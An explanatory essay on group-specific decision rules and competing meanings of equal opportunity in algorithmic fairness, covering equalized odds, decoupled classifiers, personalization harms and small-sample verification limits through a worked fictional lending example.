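# Separate decision rules for racial groups and the conflict with equal opportunity

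## What a group-specific rule is, and two meanings of equal opportunity

Lenders, hospitals and courts use algorithms to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a patient has a disease, or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Predictions of reoffending go back to the 1920s and automated credit scoring to the middle of the twentieth century, according to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report from a workshop held at Harvard by the Computing Community Consortium, a US computer science body.

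Many of these algorithms apply one rule to everybody. A group-specific rule works differently for different groups, here racial groups. People consider such rules because a single rule can make very different mistakes in each group. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending within two years. It found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as medium or high risk roughly twice as often as white defendants. Some scholars then proposed giving such tools access to race to even out the errors, a proposal that the philosophers Purves and Davis examine in *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* Critics reply that a rule which treats the races differently denies people an equal opportunity. Supporters of equal error rates also appeal to equal opportunity,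 but mean something else by it.

### Three places where race can enter

A decision rule turns facts about a person into a recommendation, such as approve or refuse. A lender, for instance, gathers an applicant's income, debts and payment history, which statisticians call features. A model fitted to the records of earlier borrowers combines the features into a score, usually an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The rule recommends approval if the score is above a cut-off chosen by the lender, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) write as R > t in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, where R is the score and t is the cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the lender approves more of the applicants who would repay, but also more of those who would not.

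Judges may not use an algorithm's recommendations, so a property of the algorithm's output may not hold for the sentences they impose. When Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing, for example, only some judges appeared to use them, according to research cited in the CCC report.

Race can enter such a procedure as one more input to a shared model, which then produces a race-aware score. For example, a lender might use a single formula that weighs income and debts the same way for everyone and adds a fixed number of points for members of one group.

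Race can also enter through separate scoring, where the features or their weights differ by group. Purves and Davis call this putting people on racial "tracks". They imagine a risk tool that adds two points for each drug conviction on a white defendant's record but only one on a Black defendant's, because police target Black Americans disproportionately for drug arrests. If two defendants each have two such convictions and six points from other features, the white defendant scores ten and the Black defendant eight. If high risk begins at ten, only the white defendant is rated high risk, and only because of race.

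Separate cut-offs leave the scores unchanged but set a different threshold for each group. In Purves and Davis's example, a white defendant counts as high risk at a score of six or higher, but a Black defendant only at eight or higher.

These designs can overlap. A shared model flexible enough to let race change the weight of every other feature amounts to separate scoring. Subtracting two points from every Black defendant's score and keeping the cut-off at six would give the same recommendations as raising the cut-off to eight for Black defendants, though the scores would have different meanings. Separate scoring is usually meant to estimate each person's risk more accurately, while separate cut-offs accept the estimates but respond to them differently by race. People dispute whether this difference matters morally. A race-blind rule doesn't use race as an input when someone applies it,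 but the other features may still carry much of the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these features "redundant encodings" when they can be used to predict race.

### A lender with one cut-off

A fictional example can define the main measures. Two racial groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people applying for the same loan. The lender's model sorts applicants into three bands by their chance of repaying, without using race as an input. Each repaid loan earns the lender $100 and each default costs it $400, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying (0.8 × $100 = 0.2 × $400). It expects to gain $50 on an applicant in the 90% band and lose $100 on one in the 60% band. It therefore sets one cut-off at 80% and approves only the top band.

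| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Repayers in A | Applicants in B | Repayers in B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 200 | 180 | Approve |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 | Refuse |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 500 | 150 | Refuse |
| All | 1,000 | 690 | 1,000 | 510 | |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here repayment. It is 69% in A and 51% in B.

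The score is calibrated within groups, meaning that people with the same score repay equally often, whatever their group. In the top band, nine in ten people in A repay, as do nine in ten in B. Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds, because a score that gave every member of A 69% and every member of B 51% would also be calibrated but nearly useless.

The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the rule approves. The lender approves 450 of 690 repayers in A (65%) and 180 of 510 in B (35%). The false positive rate is the share of people who would default whom the rule approves, which is 50 of 310 in A (16%) and 20 of 490 in B (4%). Who is harmed by a false positive depends on what "positive" means. In lending, a false positive is a bad loan, which mostly hurts the lender. In a tool like COMPAS, "positive" means high risk, so a false positive is a person whom the court may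 lock up for a crime that would never have happened.

Calibration concerns the share of people with a given score who repay, while the true positive rate is the share of repayers who had a high enough score. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within groups does not, in general, also have equal error rates across groups. In the example, the true positive rates differ because 150 of B's 510 repayers are in the bottom band, compared with only 60 of A's 690. The lender cannot tell those 150 from the 350 members of B in the same band who would default.

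### Same standard, unequal rates

One understanding of equal opportunity, the same-standard norm, says that everyone should face the same relevant standard. The lender has done nothing wrong by this norm, because in either group an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying gets the loan and an applicant with a 60% chance does not. The CCC report describes a single threshold on estimated risk as "holding all individuals to the same standard", and adds that this approach generally violates the formal definitions of fairness that computer scientists have proposed.

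One of those definitions is the equal opportunity criterion of Hardt and colleagues. It requires equal true positive rates:

Pr(approved | repays, group A) = Pr(approved | repays, group B)

In the loan case, they say, people who repay their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one. The lender fails this test because it approves 65% of the members of A who would repay but only 35% of those in B. The criterion places no condition on the people who would default. Equalized odds, the stricter requirement in the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates, and the lender fails that too.

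Both requirements differ from demographic parity, which would require the lender to approve equal shares of the two groups (it approves 50% of A and 20% of B). If the lender could predict every repayment, it would approve 690 people in A and 510 in B. This would violate demographic parity, but the true positive rate would be 100% in both groups. Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage of their criterion that a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, therefore associate this criterion with the view that groups may fare differently where the legitimate aims of the decision justify the difference.

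The perfect predictor also satisfies the same-standard norm, so the two meanings of equal opportunity conflict only because prediction is imperfect. Someone who holds the same-standard norm compares a refused applicant with other people who looked equally risky on the day, while someone who holds the equal opportunity criterion compares her with other people who would in fact have repaid, which nobody could know on the day. I think a refused applicant from B who would have repaid has a real complaint under the criterion, and that the lender can fairly reply that it treated her exactly as it treated everyone with her score.

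Moving the shared cut-off does not remove the conflict. If the lender also approved everyone in the 60% band, it would reach 91% of A's repayers and 71% of B's. The only shared cut-offs that equalise the true positive rates in this example approve everybody or nobody. Equality of the second kind is easy to achieve when everyone gets the same answer. In a case from Fazelpour and Lipton, a judge who denies parole to every defendant treats all groups alike, but each defendant can still object to how the judge treated him. Any other way of equalising the rates here requires separate cut-offs, which give different answers to some people with the same score.

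### Where philosophers' accounts fall

The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. It can mean a constraint on how someone may choose among applicants, or an ideal for a whole society, for example that class should not limit anyone's prospects. The same-standard norm is a constraint of the first kind.

Its closest counterpart in philosophy is formal equality of opportunity, also known as careers open to talents. Anyone may apply, the selector judges applications on their merits, and the best qualified get the places. Richard Arneson, who wrote the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, extends this to credit, where banks should take applications from anyone and choose among them by expected profit. The lender with the 80% cut-off follows this rule.

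Accounts of formal equality differ on whether an employer may use race as a proxy. Arneson describes an employer who values steady attendance, knows that absenteeism is somewhat higher among African-American youths, and sets all their applications aside. Arneson reasons that if the ideal requires only that firms treat everyone equally as a possible source of gain, this statistical discrimination does not violate it, even though some countries' laws forbid it. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives more space to the opposite view. People who value open competition for its own sake can condemn the use of race as a proxy because it disadvantages qualified individuals, and people who care only about finding the best candidate can still object that the proxy is imperfect. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) links formal equality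 to "fairness through blindness", which a hiring algorithm satisfies if it ignores gender and sets men and women the same educational requirement, even where prejudice has kept women out of higher education. "The same standard" can therefore mean applying one cutoff to the best available estimate for each applicant, even if that estimate uses race, or it can mean not using race at any point.

The hiring case also shows why many philosophers find formal equality insufficient. Bernard Williams made the point in 1962 with the example of a society that opens its warrior class to anyone strong enough, while only the rich eat well enough to become strong. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) proposes fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their class of origin. Applied to the loans, this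 principle raises the question of why half of group B is in the bottom band but only a fifth of group A, though it does not supply a cut-off. Rawls meant his principles for the basic institutions of society and denied that they cover "distributions of particular goods to particular individuals". He also framed this principle around class, so applying it to race is an extension.

Writers on algorithms disagree about which statistic, if any, expresses Rawls's idea. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that equal true positive rates do not, even though that criterion is also called equal opportunity. It argues that if opportunities were equal, we should expect demographic parity, perhaps after allowing for some relevant differences. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) also lists statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, among the measures that codify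 Rawls's principle. The 2018 *Moral Framework* paper states the principle as a condition on people who make the same effort in different circumstances. If repayment counts as the effort and race as the circumstance, that condition, applied to people who repay, is the equal opportunity criterion. The disagreement is about whether repayment is the applicant's own doing or partly a product of the same unequal circumstances.

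In *Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) divide a population into types, each made up of people who share the same circumstances, meaning factors beyond their control that affect the outcome. They measure a person's effort by rank within the type, because the type's overall pattern of behaviour is itself a circumstance. The best policy in their account maximizes the outcome of the worst-off type at each rank, summed over all ranks. In an essay for the Boston Review, the economist John Roemer imagines a white female college professor who has smoked for 8 years and a Black male steelworker who has smoked for 30. If each is at the median for their type, he holds them equally responsible and thinks society should cover the same share of their care if they develop lung cancer.

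This standard is group-relative by design, but it does not lead to equal true positive rates. Suppose race were the only circumstance and an applicant's rank in the lender's scores stood for effort. The top half of A is its 500 applicants in the 90% band. The top half of B is 200 people in the 90% band and 300 in the 60% band. Approving both halves would give loans to 65% of A's repayers and 71% of B's. Roemer was also writing about how a society should share out medical care, schooling and income, not about a bank that has to break even.

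### Four views

There are four kinds of proposal for the lender's problem. The first is to fit a separate model to each group, because the same facts can predict repayment differently in each and a shared model may work badly for one of them. The second is to equalise the groups' true positive rates, using separate cut-offs where necessary. The third is to make the risk estimates as accurate as possible, using race as an input if it helps, and then apply a single cut-off to everyone. The fourth is a race-blind rule, which keeps race out of both the score and the cut-off.

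## The case for a separate model for each group

The argument for separate models is that they can be more accurate. A simple shared model gives each fact about an applicant the same weight for everybody, but credit scores, for instance, are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups, according to research that Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney cite in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025).

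The fictional lender from the last section could gain from better predictions. Suppose a model fitted only to B's records could divide the 500 people in B's 30% band into 150 with a 90% chance of repaying and 350 with a 4% chance. The lender would keep its 80% cut-off and approve the 150. It would earn another $7,500, the true positive rate in B would rise from 35% to 62%, and nobody in A would lose a loan. A's rate is 65%, so most of the gap would close without lowering the cut-off for anyone.

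### One feature, two directions

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, give an extreme case. One feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but people with a positive value have the outcome in the majority and don't have it in the minority. A linear rule adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. The most accurate linear rule that ignores group membership gets everyone in the majority right and everyone in the minority wrong.

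Adding group membership as an input does not solve the problem. In a linear rule it only adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, so a high value of the feature still counts in the same direction for everyone. No such rule does better than a coin toss in both groups at once, whereas using a separate linear rule for each group produces no mistakes.

Dwork and colleagues think the badly served group has a complaint because another rule would be more accurate for its members and approve the same number of them, leaving their position relative to other groups unchanged. But separate rules can give two applicants with identical files opposite answers because of their race. The same-standard norm forbids this if it requires decisions to be race-blind, but not if it allows race to be used to improve the estimate.

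### The cost of coupling

Dwork and colleagues call a model coupled if the groups share it and decoupled if each group has its own. They measure what sharing can cost as follows, where loss is the average penalty for errors:

cost of coupling = the largest value, over all possible populations, of (lowest loss of any shared model − lowest loss of any set of separate models)

The shared model may use group membership as an input, and all the models must come from the same family, such as linear models. In the worst case, the shared model's loss exceeds that of separate models by at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear yes-or-no rules and decision trees of limited size.

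For the linear families, the proof uses a small version of the opposite-directions example. There are two groups and one feature that is either 0 or 1, giving four equally common kinds of people. In one group the outcome equals the feature, and in the other it equals one minus the feature. A separate line for each group fits perfectly. The best shared regression predicts 1/2 for everybody, so its squared error is 1/4. A shared yes-or-no rule must get at least one of the four kinds wrong, so its error rate is at least 1/4.

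A decision tree reaches an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. If its size is unbounded, it can first ask which group a person belongs to and then continue with a complete tree for each group. This single tree can do anything separate trees can, so the cost of coupling is zero. Dwork and colleagues describe unbounded trees as "already decoupled".

When a shared decision tree can have only so many leaves, the groups have to split them. The proof uses an outcome that depends on whether a person has an odd or even number of certain yes-or-no features, one of which is group membership. The limit gives each group's own tree just enough leaves to check all the remaining features. A shared tree of the same size gives at least half the population an answer without checking every feature, and those answers are wrong half the time, so its error rate is at least 1/4. Designers still limit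 the size of their models because larger ones need more data.

The figure of 1/4 comes from a population constructed to make a shared model perform badly, so a lender can't use it to estimate how much worse its own shared model is. In such a population, whichever shared model the lender picks from the family, some group could have had a model at least 1/4 better for it, and collecting more records would not change that. A richer family of models might, so the argument is strongest against simple formulas that use the same weights for every group.

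### How decoupling works

The procedure in Dwork and colleagues' paper can use any standard learning algorithm. The designer divides the past records by group and runs the algorithm on each group separately. Each run produces a list of candidate classifiers, with the one that makes the fewest errors for each number of people approved. In practice, a designer can usually produce this list by fitting one score for the group and moving the cut-off.

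The designer also defines a joint loss, a formula that gives the decisions for all groups a single score, where lower is better. It can count errors alone or add a penalty for differences between groups. The procedure then tries every combination of one candidate per group and keeps the one with the lowest joint loss. For two groups of 1,000 people each, there are at most about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

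Take the fictional lender's three bands as if separate models had produced them, and count every wrong approval and every wrong refusal as one error. Approving the top two bands in both groups gives the fewest errors, 26% of all applicants, but it approves 80% of A and 50% of B. Approving only the top band in A and the top two in B approves half of each group, with 29% errors. One of the joint losses in the paper is

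λ × error rate + (1 − λ) × (the sum of the distances between each group's approval rate and the average of those rates)

The distances add up to 0.30 for the first option and zero for the second, so the second is chosen if λ is below about 0.91. By choosing λ, the designer states how many extra errors to accept in exchange for equal approval rates. Dwork and colleagues see making this trade-off explicit as an advantage of their method.

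In the second option, the lender approves people in the 60% band if they belong to B and refuses them if they belong to A. Decoupling can therefore introduce separate cut-offs as well as separate scores. If the joint loss counts only errors, each group gets its own most accurate classifier.

A small group may have too few records to support its own model. For this case, Dwork and colleagues add transfer learning, which uses data from one population to improve predictions in another. The designer fits the small group's model to everyone's records but multiplies the weight of the other groups' records by a number θ, which ranges from 0 (ignore them) to 1 (treat them like the group's own). The designer can try several values of θ and keep the one whose model predicts best on records held back from the fitting. The other groups' records should get more weight when the groups are more similar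 and when the small group has fewer records. According to the paper's error bound, a group above a certain size does best by ignoring the other groups' records.

### When the joint loss rewards mistakes

The search is certain to find the best combination for the training records only if the joint loss is monotonic, meaning that extra errors never reduce the loss when the number of approvals in each group stays the same. The procedure needs this property because it has already discarded all but the most accurate candidate for each number of approvals. Suppose a lender approves someone who will default and refuses someone in the same group who would repay. Swapping the two decisions corrects both errors without changing the number of approvals. If the loss is monotonic, the swap never increases it, so the discarded candidates were not needed.

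Most of the joint losses that Dwork and colleagues list are monotonic, including those for equal approval rates. The exception penalises differences in false negative rates. The false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, or 100% minus the true positive rate, so equalising it is equivalent to meeting the equal opportunity criterion.

This loss can fall when the lender makes more mistakes. The fictional lender's true positive rates are 65% in A and 35% in B. It could close this gap by refusing 206 of the repayers it now approves in A and approving 206 defaulters from A in their place. The number of approvals would stay the same, but nobody in B would be better off. This change would still lower the loss if the loss gave enough weight to the gap.

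Dwork and colleagues compare this with a teacher who plans a semester to minimise the gap in performance between two groups of students. If no plan can raise the weaker group to the stronger group's level, the teacher can still shrink the gap by teaching the stronger group badly. For a loss that combines the groups' total error with the gap between their error rates, they prove that this problem begins when the gap has more than half the weight. They conclude that minimising a gap can be a bad goal even when the gap is a good measure of unfairness. They do not claim that a fair loss has to be monotonic, and they accept that someone might prefer a lottery to any inequity.

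This objection to the equal opportunity criterion is weaker than it may seem, because the lender can also equalise true positive rates by approving more people in B, using separate cut-offs of the kind Hardt and colleagues derive. Those cut-offs are already on the candidate lists. However, the procedure loses the guarantee that no discarded candidate would have given a lower joint loss.

### Tests without race

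Dwork and colleagues tested decoupling on 47 public datasets, though they give the number as 45 when describing the results. They had no data on race or other sensitive traits, so they used the first suitable two-valued feature in each dataset as a stand-in for group membership. In one dataset, this was the row of the white king on a chessboard. They compared three versions of linear regression: one ignored the stand-in, one used it as an input to a shared model, and one fitted a separate model for each group with transfer learning.

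Separate models reduced the error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. Without transfer learning, however, the shared model clearly beat the separate ones on a number of datasets. Every group in these datasets had at least 100 records, so a lender with only a few dozen borrowers from a minority group has reason to worry about fitting a model to them alone.

The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise suits in photographs, using 462 pictures of men in suits and 44 of women in suits. The shared and separate classifiers were both 94.5% accurate. The shared one ranked a woman in a tuxedo among its top ten women in suits, which may mean that it relied on features of men's typical clothing. The researchers call this result anecdotal.

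The tests show that separate linear models often predict better when some feature divides the data. Results from data split by a row on a chessboard, for example, do not show how often race is such a feature. Using linear regression also favours decoupling, because it cannot let one feature change the weight of another unless the designer adds a term for that.

### When splitting helps

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, work out which populations gain from separate models. They compare them with the best group-blind rule, whereas the cost of coupling compares them with a shared model that knows each person's group. Their measure also describes a given population instead of the worst one imaginable:

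benefit of splitting = (loss of the worse-off group under the best group-blind rule) − (loss of the worse-off group under the best separate rules)

With unlimited data, the benefit of separate models is never negative. It is largest when the two groups have similar features but those features predict different outcomes. For example, suppose applicants with a certain file are equally common in both groups, but 90% of them repay in group A and 50% in group B. The group-blind estimate that minimizes the larger of the two groups' errors is 70%, which is 20 points off for each group. Separate models remove this error by estimating 90% for A and 50% for B.

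Separate models have no benefit if people with the same file repay equally often in both groups. They also have no benefit if the groups' files do not overlap at all, because a single, flexible enough rule that does not use race can then tell the groups apart by their files and treat them much as separate models would.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues give a similar condition in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025). Group membership improves the best possible prediction only if it still carries information about the outcome once the model has used the other features. They add that the best prediction for each group does not, in general, produce equal true positive rates.

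A hospital that switches to a more accurate model can stop satisfying equal opportunity, which requires catching the same share of sick people in each group. If a disease produces the same range of test results in two groups but is more common in one, a group-blind cut-off on the test result catches the same share of sick people in both. A model that also uses group membership is more accurate because it gives higher estimates to the group where the disease is more common. With a single cut-off on those estimates, however, it tends to catch a larger share of the sick people in that group.

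Wang and colleagues also ran tests on 40 public datasets, again with a stand-in for the sensitive trait and with at least 8,000 records per group. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and then decision trees up to seven questions deep. Where groups differed both in their features and in which rule suited them best, splitting brought a noticeable benefit in every dataset with logistic regression. It brought little in some of those datasets with trees, because a more flexible group-blind model had already picked up much of the difference.

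But when a group has few records, a model fitted only to that group may pick up chance patterns in them, which statisticians call overfitting, and then do worse than a shared model on new applicants. In Wang and colleagues' bounds, the uncertainty grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records in the smaller group, so halving it takes about four times as many records. The group that a shared model serves worst may also have too few records for a model of its own.

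### Groups that lose from the use of their own data

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that using group membership can reduce total errors while making some groups worse off. Its constructed example of 101 people compares a generic model that does not use sex or age with a personalised model that adds points for each.

| Group | Have the outcome | Do not have it | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model |
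|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

The generic model predicts "no" for everyone, because slightly more people lack the outcome than have it. The personalised model adds enough points for being young to classify young men correctly, and enough for being female to classify old women correctly. Young women receive both sets of points, so the model wrongly predicts "yes" for all 24 of them. A designer who looks only at total errors will see them fall by more than half.

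The errors in this example come from adding up points. Four separate models would make no errors, so the example is evidence against crude uses of group data and for full separation. Results on real data were mixed. The researchers compared several techniques on six sets of clinical data, with groups defined by age and either sex or HIV status. In four of the six, logistic regression with added points for each trait significantly increased the error rate of at least one group. Separate models removed all such harm in a dataset on heart patients, but in another dataset they increased the error by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30. No technique avoided harm in every dataset, and the researchers advise checking for it.

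They propose two conditions to check, which they take from earlier work by Ustun, Liu and Parkes:

- No worse off: a group's error under its own version of the model is no higher than under the generic model.
- No envy: a group's error under its own version is no higher than it would be under any other group's version.

If both conditions hold, people who want accurate predictions have no reason to hide or misreport their group. Checking the conditions requires one extra model, the generic one, and a series of statistical tests on new data. Six groups require six comparisons with the generic model and 30 between groups.

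If a group fails the test, the designer can give it the generic model, or whichever of the generic, personalised and separate models is most accurate for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried this with 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, predicting who would die in intensive care. Adding sex and race cut the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 for men in the "other" racial category. Men in that category would have received better predictions by reporting any other race. Going back to the generic model removed the harm to both groups.

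The personalised model was wrong about 55.5% of Black women, and a model trained only on their records cut the error rate to below 30%. That is a large gain, although the test set had only about 400 patients across six groups. After these changes, the hospital would use race to predict outcomes for some patients but not for others.

The conditions suit medicine better than lending, because patients usually want an accurate diagnosis, while loan applicants usually want the loan. A separate model could become more accurate about group B by refusing more people who would default, and B would meet both conditions even though fewer of its members got loans. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes every group benefits from accuracy. The conditions also concern averages, so they do not protect an individual whose prediction gets worse.

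### Checking the gain with few records

Using separate models only where they help requires knowing where they help. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) shows how hard this can be for models that read heart ultrasound scans. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of sick and healthy people a model classifies correctly. The confidence intervals spanned 21.1 percentage points for white patients and between 66.6 and 100 points for the other racial groups, and an interval 100 points wide is consistent with either a perfect model or a useless one.

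Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculate how reliably the best possible statistical test could distinguish a model that improves predictions for every group by some minimum amount from one that fails to help at least one group. With 100 people split into two groups by one trait and a minimum gain of one percentage point, even that test is wrong more than 40% of the time in the worst case, compared with 50% for guessing.

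For yes-or-no predictions and groups of equal size, their formula for the smallest usable group is

m = log(4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)² + 1) / log(1 + ε²)

where k is the number of two-valued traits, v is the chance of error that the designer will tolerate and ε is the minimum gain. With one trait and a tolerance of 25%, detecting a gain of one point takes about 11,000 people in each group, while a gain of five points takes about 440. These are minimum requirements, and a real test may need more. A lender with a few hundred minority borrowers could therefore hope to confirm a large improvement but not a small one.

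Cornelis and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They added age and race to its inputs and tested it on 13,337 patients. The overall error rate fell by 0.26 percentage points, and both white groups gained. The error rate rose by 0.26 points for older non-white patients and by 2.16 points for younger ones, which amounts to about 15 of the 696 patients in that group. No test on these data could be reliable for the minimum gain they had chosen, 0.2 points, and they expect that a hospital would keep the generic model. When they predicted the length of stay itself, all four groups gained, and a test was feasible because an error in days gives more information about each patient than a right or wrong prediction.

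Dividing people more finely makes the problem worse. Dwork and colleagues admit that it is unclear which combinations of traits a designer should consider, or how far to subdivide. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) proves that with 19 or more two-valued traits, no one could reliably verify that every group benefits, even with data on eight billion people. Those 19 traits would divide the eight billion into 524,288 groups averaging about 15,000 people each. No lender would use that many traits, but race, sex and age bands alone can leave some groups very small.

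*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) measures model performance using patients with both known and unknown outcomes, estimating the unknown outcomes from several models' scores. In a test on hospital records, this made the error in measuring performance by racial group 2.6 times smaller than using only patients with known outcomes. The method depends on its estimates of the missing outcomes, which may be worse for some groups.

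Other methods search for groups that a model serves badly instead of starting with race. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses a decision tree to find kinds of patients for whom a clinical model's risk estimates are inaccurate. Because results for small groups can be unstable, it recommends checking them on new data and repeating the analysis without the smallest groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) finds that the chance of detecting a real difference drops sharply as groups get narrower, and that standard confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in very small ones. A hospital that tests dozens of small groups in the usual way may therefore miss real harm in some and raise false alarms about others.

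Scarce data is a problem for a shared model too. Fallah and colleagues study a single linear model that serves two groups, and find that fitting it to limited records can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even if the overall loss hardly changes. The best remedy depends on how much the groups differ. If the features that predict default differ a lot between them, and the lender has no other source of information about its applicants' features, it should collect repayment records from a similar number of borrowers in each group.

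## The case for equal true positive rates

More accurate predictions do not by themselves give people who would repay the same chance of a loan in every group. Hardt and colleagues' method equalizes those chances directly by adjusting each group's cut-off until the true positive rates match, leaving the lender's model unchanged. To set the cut-offs, the lender needs to know only each past borrower's score and group, and whether the person repaid.

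### Objections to two simpler rules

Hardt and colleagues object to the alternative of ignoring race because it guarantees very little. If other features reveal an applicant's race, a race-blind rule can be the same as a rule that uses race to maximise profit. A lender may also find it too expensive to work out who in a small group is a good risk, and so refuse most of the group, including people who would repay, whether or not race is an input.

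The lender could also approve the same share of each group, as demographic parity requires, but still select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This can happen without ill will if the lender has too few records from B to know whom to choose. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ, as they do in the lending example.

### What the criterion requires

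Let Y be the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not), D the decision (1 if the lender approves) and G the applicant's group. Equalized odds requires D to be independent of G given Y. In other words, once we know whether someone would repay, learning their group tells us nothing more about their chance of approval. With two groups, this means

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

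The equal opportunity criterion keeps only the condition for y = 1.

A score can also satisfy equalized odds, which means that its values are distributed the same way across groups among people who repay, and also among people who default. Any shared cut-off then gives the groups equal true and false positive rates. The fictional lender's score does not have this property.

An auditor can check either criterion without seeing the model or its features, which helps when a company keeps its formula secret. But the check ignores why the groups differ, and Hardt and colleagues show that two situations with very different causes can produce identical statistics. They therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate and do not accept a pass as proof of fairness.

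The idea is older than machine learning. In *Bias in Selection* (1973), Nancy Cole, an American specialist in educational testing, proposed that when people are selected by test scores, those who would succeed if selected should have the same probability of selection, whatever their group.

Hardt and colleagues also make a moral argument about who should bear the consequences of imperfect prediction. With one cut-off at 80%, 330 of B's 510 repayers go without a loan because the lender cannot recognise them. If the lender has to approve more people in B, some of them will default, and the lender will cover the losses. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker, which they think is reasonable because the lender, unlike applicants, can pay for better data or a better model. The argument assumes that the lender closes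 the gap by lending more to B.

### From ROC curves to cut-offs

The method uses a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Each group has its own curve, which runs from (0, 0), where the lender approves nobody, to (1, 1), where it approves everybody. In the lending example, the 80% cut-off gives A a false positive rate of 0.16 and a true positive rate of 0.65, and gives B rates of 0.04 and 0.35. A shared cut-off of 50% would raise these rates to 0.55 and 0.91 for A, and to 0.29 and 0.71 for B.

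To satisfy the equal opportunity criterion, the lender needs a point at the same height on both groups' curves. It can draw a horizontal line at a target true positive rate and read off the cut-off where each curve meets it. If the curves are continuous, which requires a fine-grained score, one fixed cut-off per group is enough. The fictional lender's score has only three bands, which is too coarse for this, so the lender would have to draw lots among the applicants in one band.

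Requiring equal true positive rates leaves open what the shared rate should be, and Hardt and colleagues choose the most profitable one. Moving a group away from the lender's preferred rate for it has a cost, which they measure on the graph as the horizontal distance between the group's curve and a straight line touching it at the most profitable point. The total cost is convex, so any local minimum is also the overall minimum, and a computer can find the best shared rate by repeatedly narrowing a range.

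Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must be at the same point, not just the same height. The curves may meet only at their ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues solve this by using two cut-offs for a group. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between at random with a fixed probability. The lender can then reach any point on a straight line between two points on the group's curve, or any point between that line and the diagonal, which represents random guessing.

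The lender can use only combinations of true and false positive rates that are achievable for both groups. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate it can give both groups is therefore the lower of the two groups' maximums. The group whose repayment the score predicts less accurately sets this limit, so the lender must discard some of its information about the other group.

In the lending example, the two curves cross where the lender approves 46% of repayers and 11% of defaulters in each group. To reach that point, it would approve a randomly chosen 70% of A's top band, all of B's top band, and a randomly chosen 29% of B's middle band. Its profit would fall from $35,000 to about $18,700. It would also reject some people in A with a 90% chance of repaying while approving some people in B with a 60% chance.

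### When adjusting a finished score is enough

A lender can build a model without considering fairness and adjust it afterwards to satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability of repayment given all the features and the applicant's group, the best adjusted rule, which uses only the score and the group, has an expected loss as low as that of any rule satisfying equalized odds. The same holds for equal opportunity. The procedure can thus use race twice, first in the score and then in the cut-off.

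The proof starts with any fair rule that uses all the features and builds a new rule from it. The new rule replaces each applicant's features with those of a random person who has the same score and group, then applies the original rule. The best possible score already contains all the information in the features about repayment, so the swap doesn't change the error rates or the expected loss. The new rule is therefore as good as the original, and it depends only on score and group.

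Real scores are never perfect, so a second result bounds the damage:

loss of the adjusted rule ≤ loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d

Here d measures how far the real score is from the ideal one. It is the largest difference, for any group, outcome and cut-off, between the shares of people that the two scores place above the cut-off. If d is one percentage point and the loss from an error is at most 1, the adjusted rule loses at most 0.028 more than the best fair rule. A lender cannot calculate d because it does not have the ideal score. The bound also compares fair rules only with each other, and the best fair rule may still be much less profitable than an unconstrained one.

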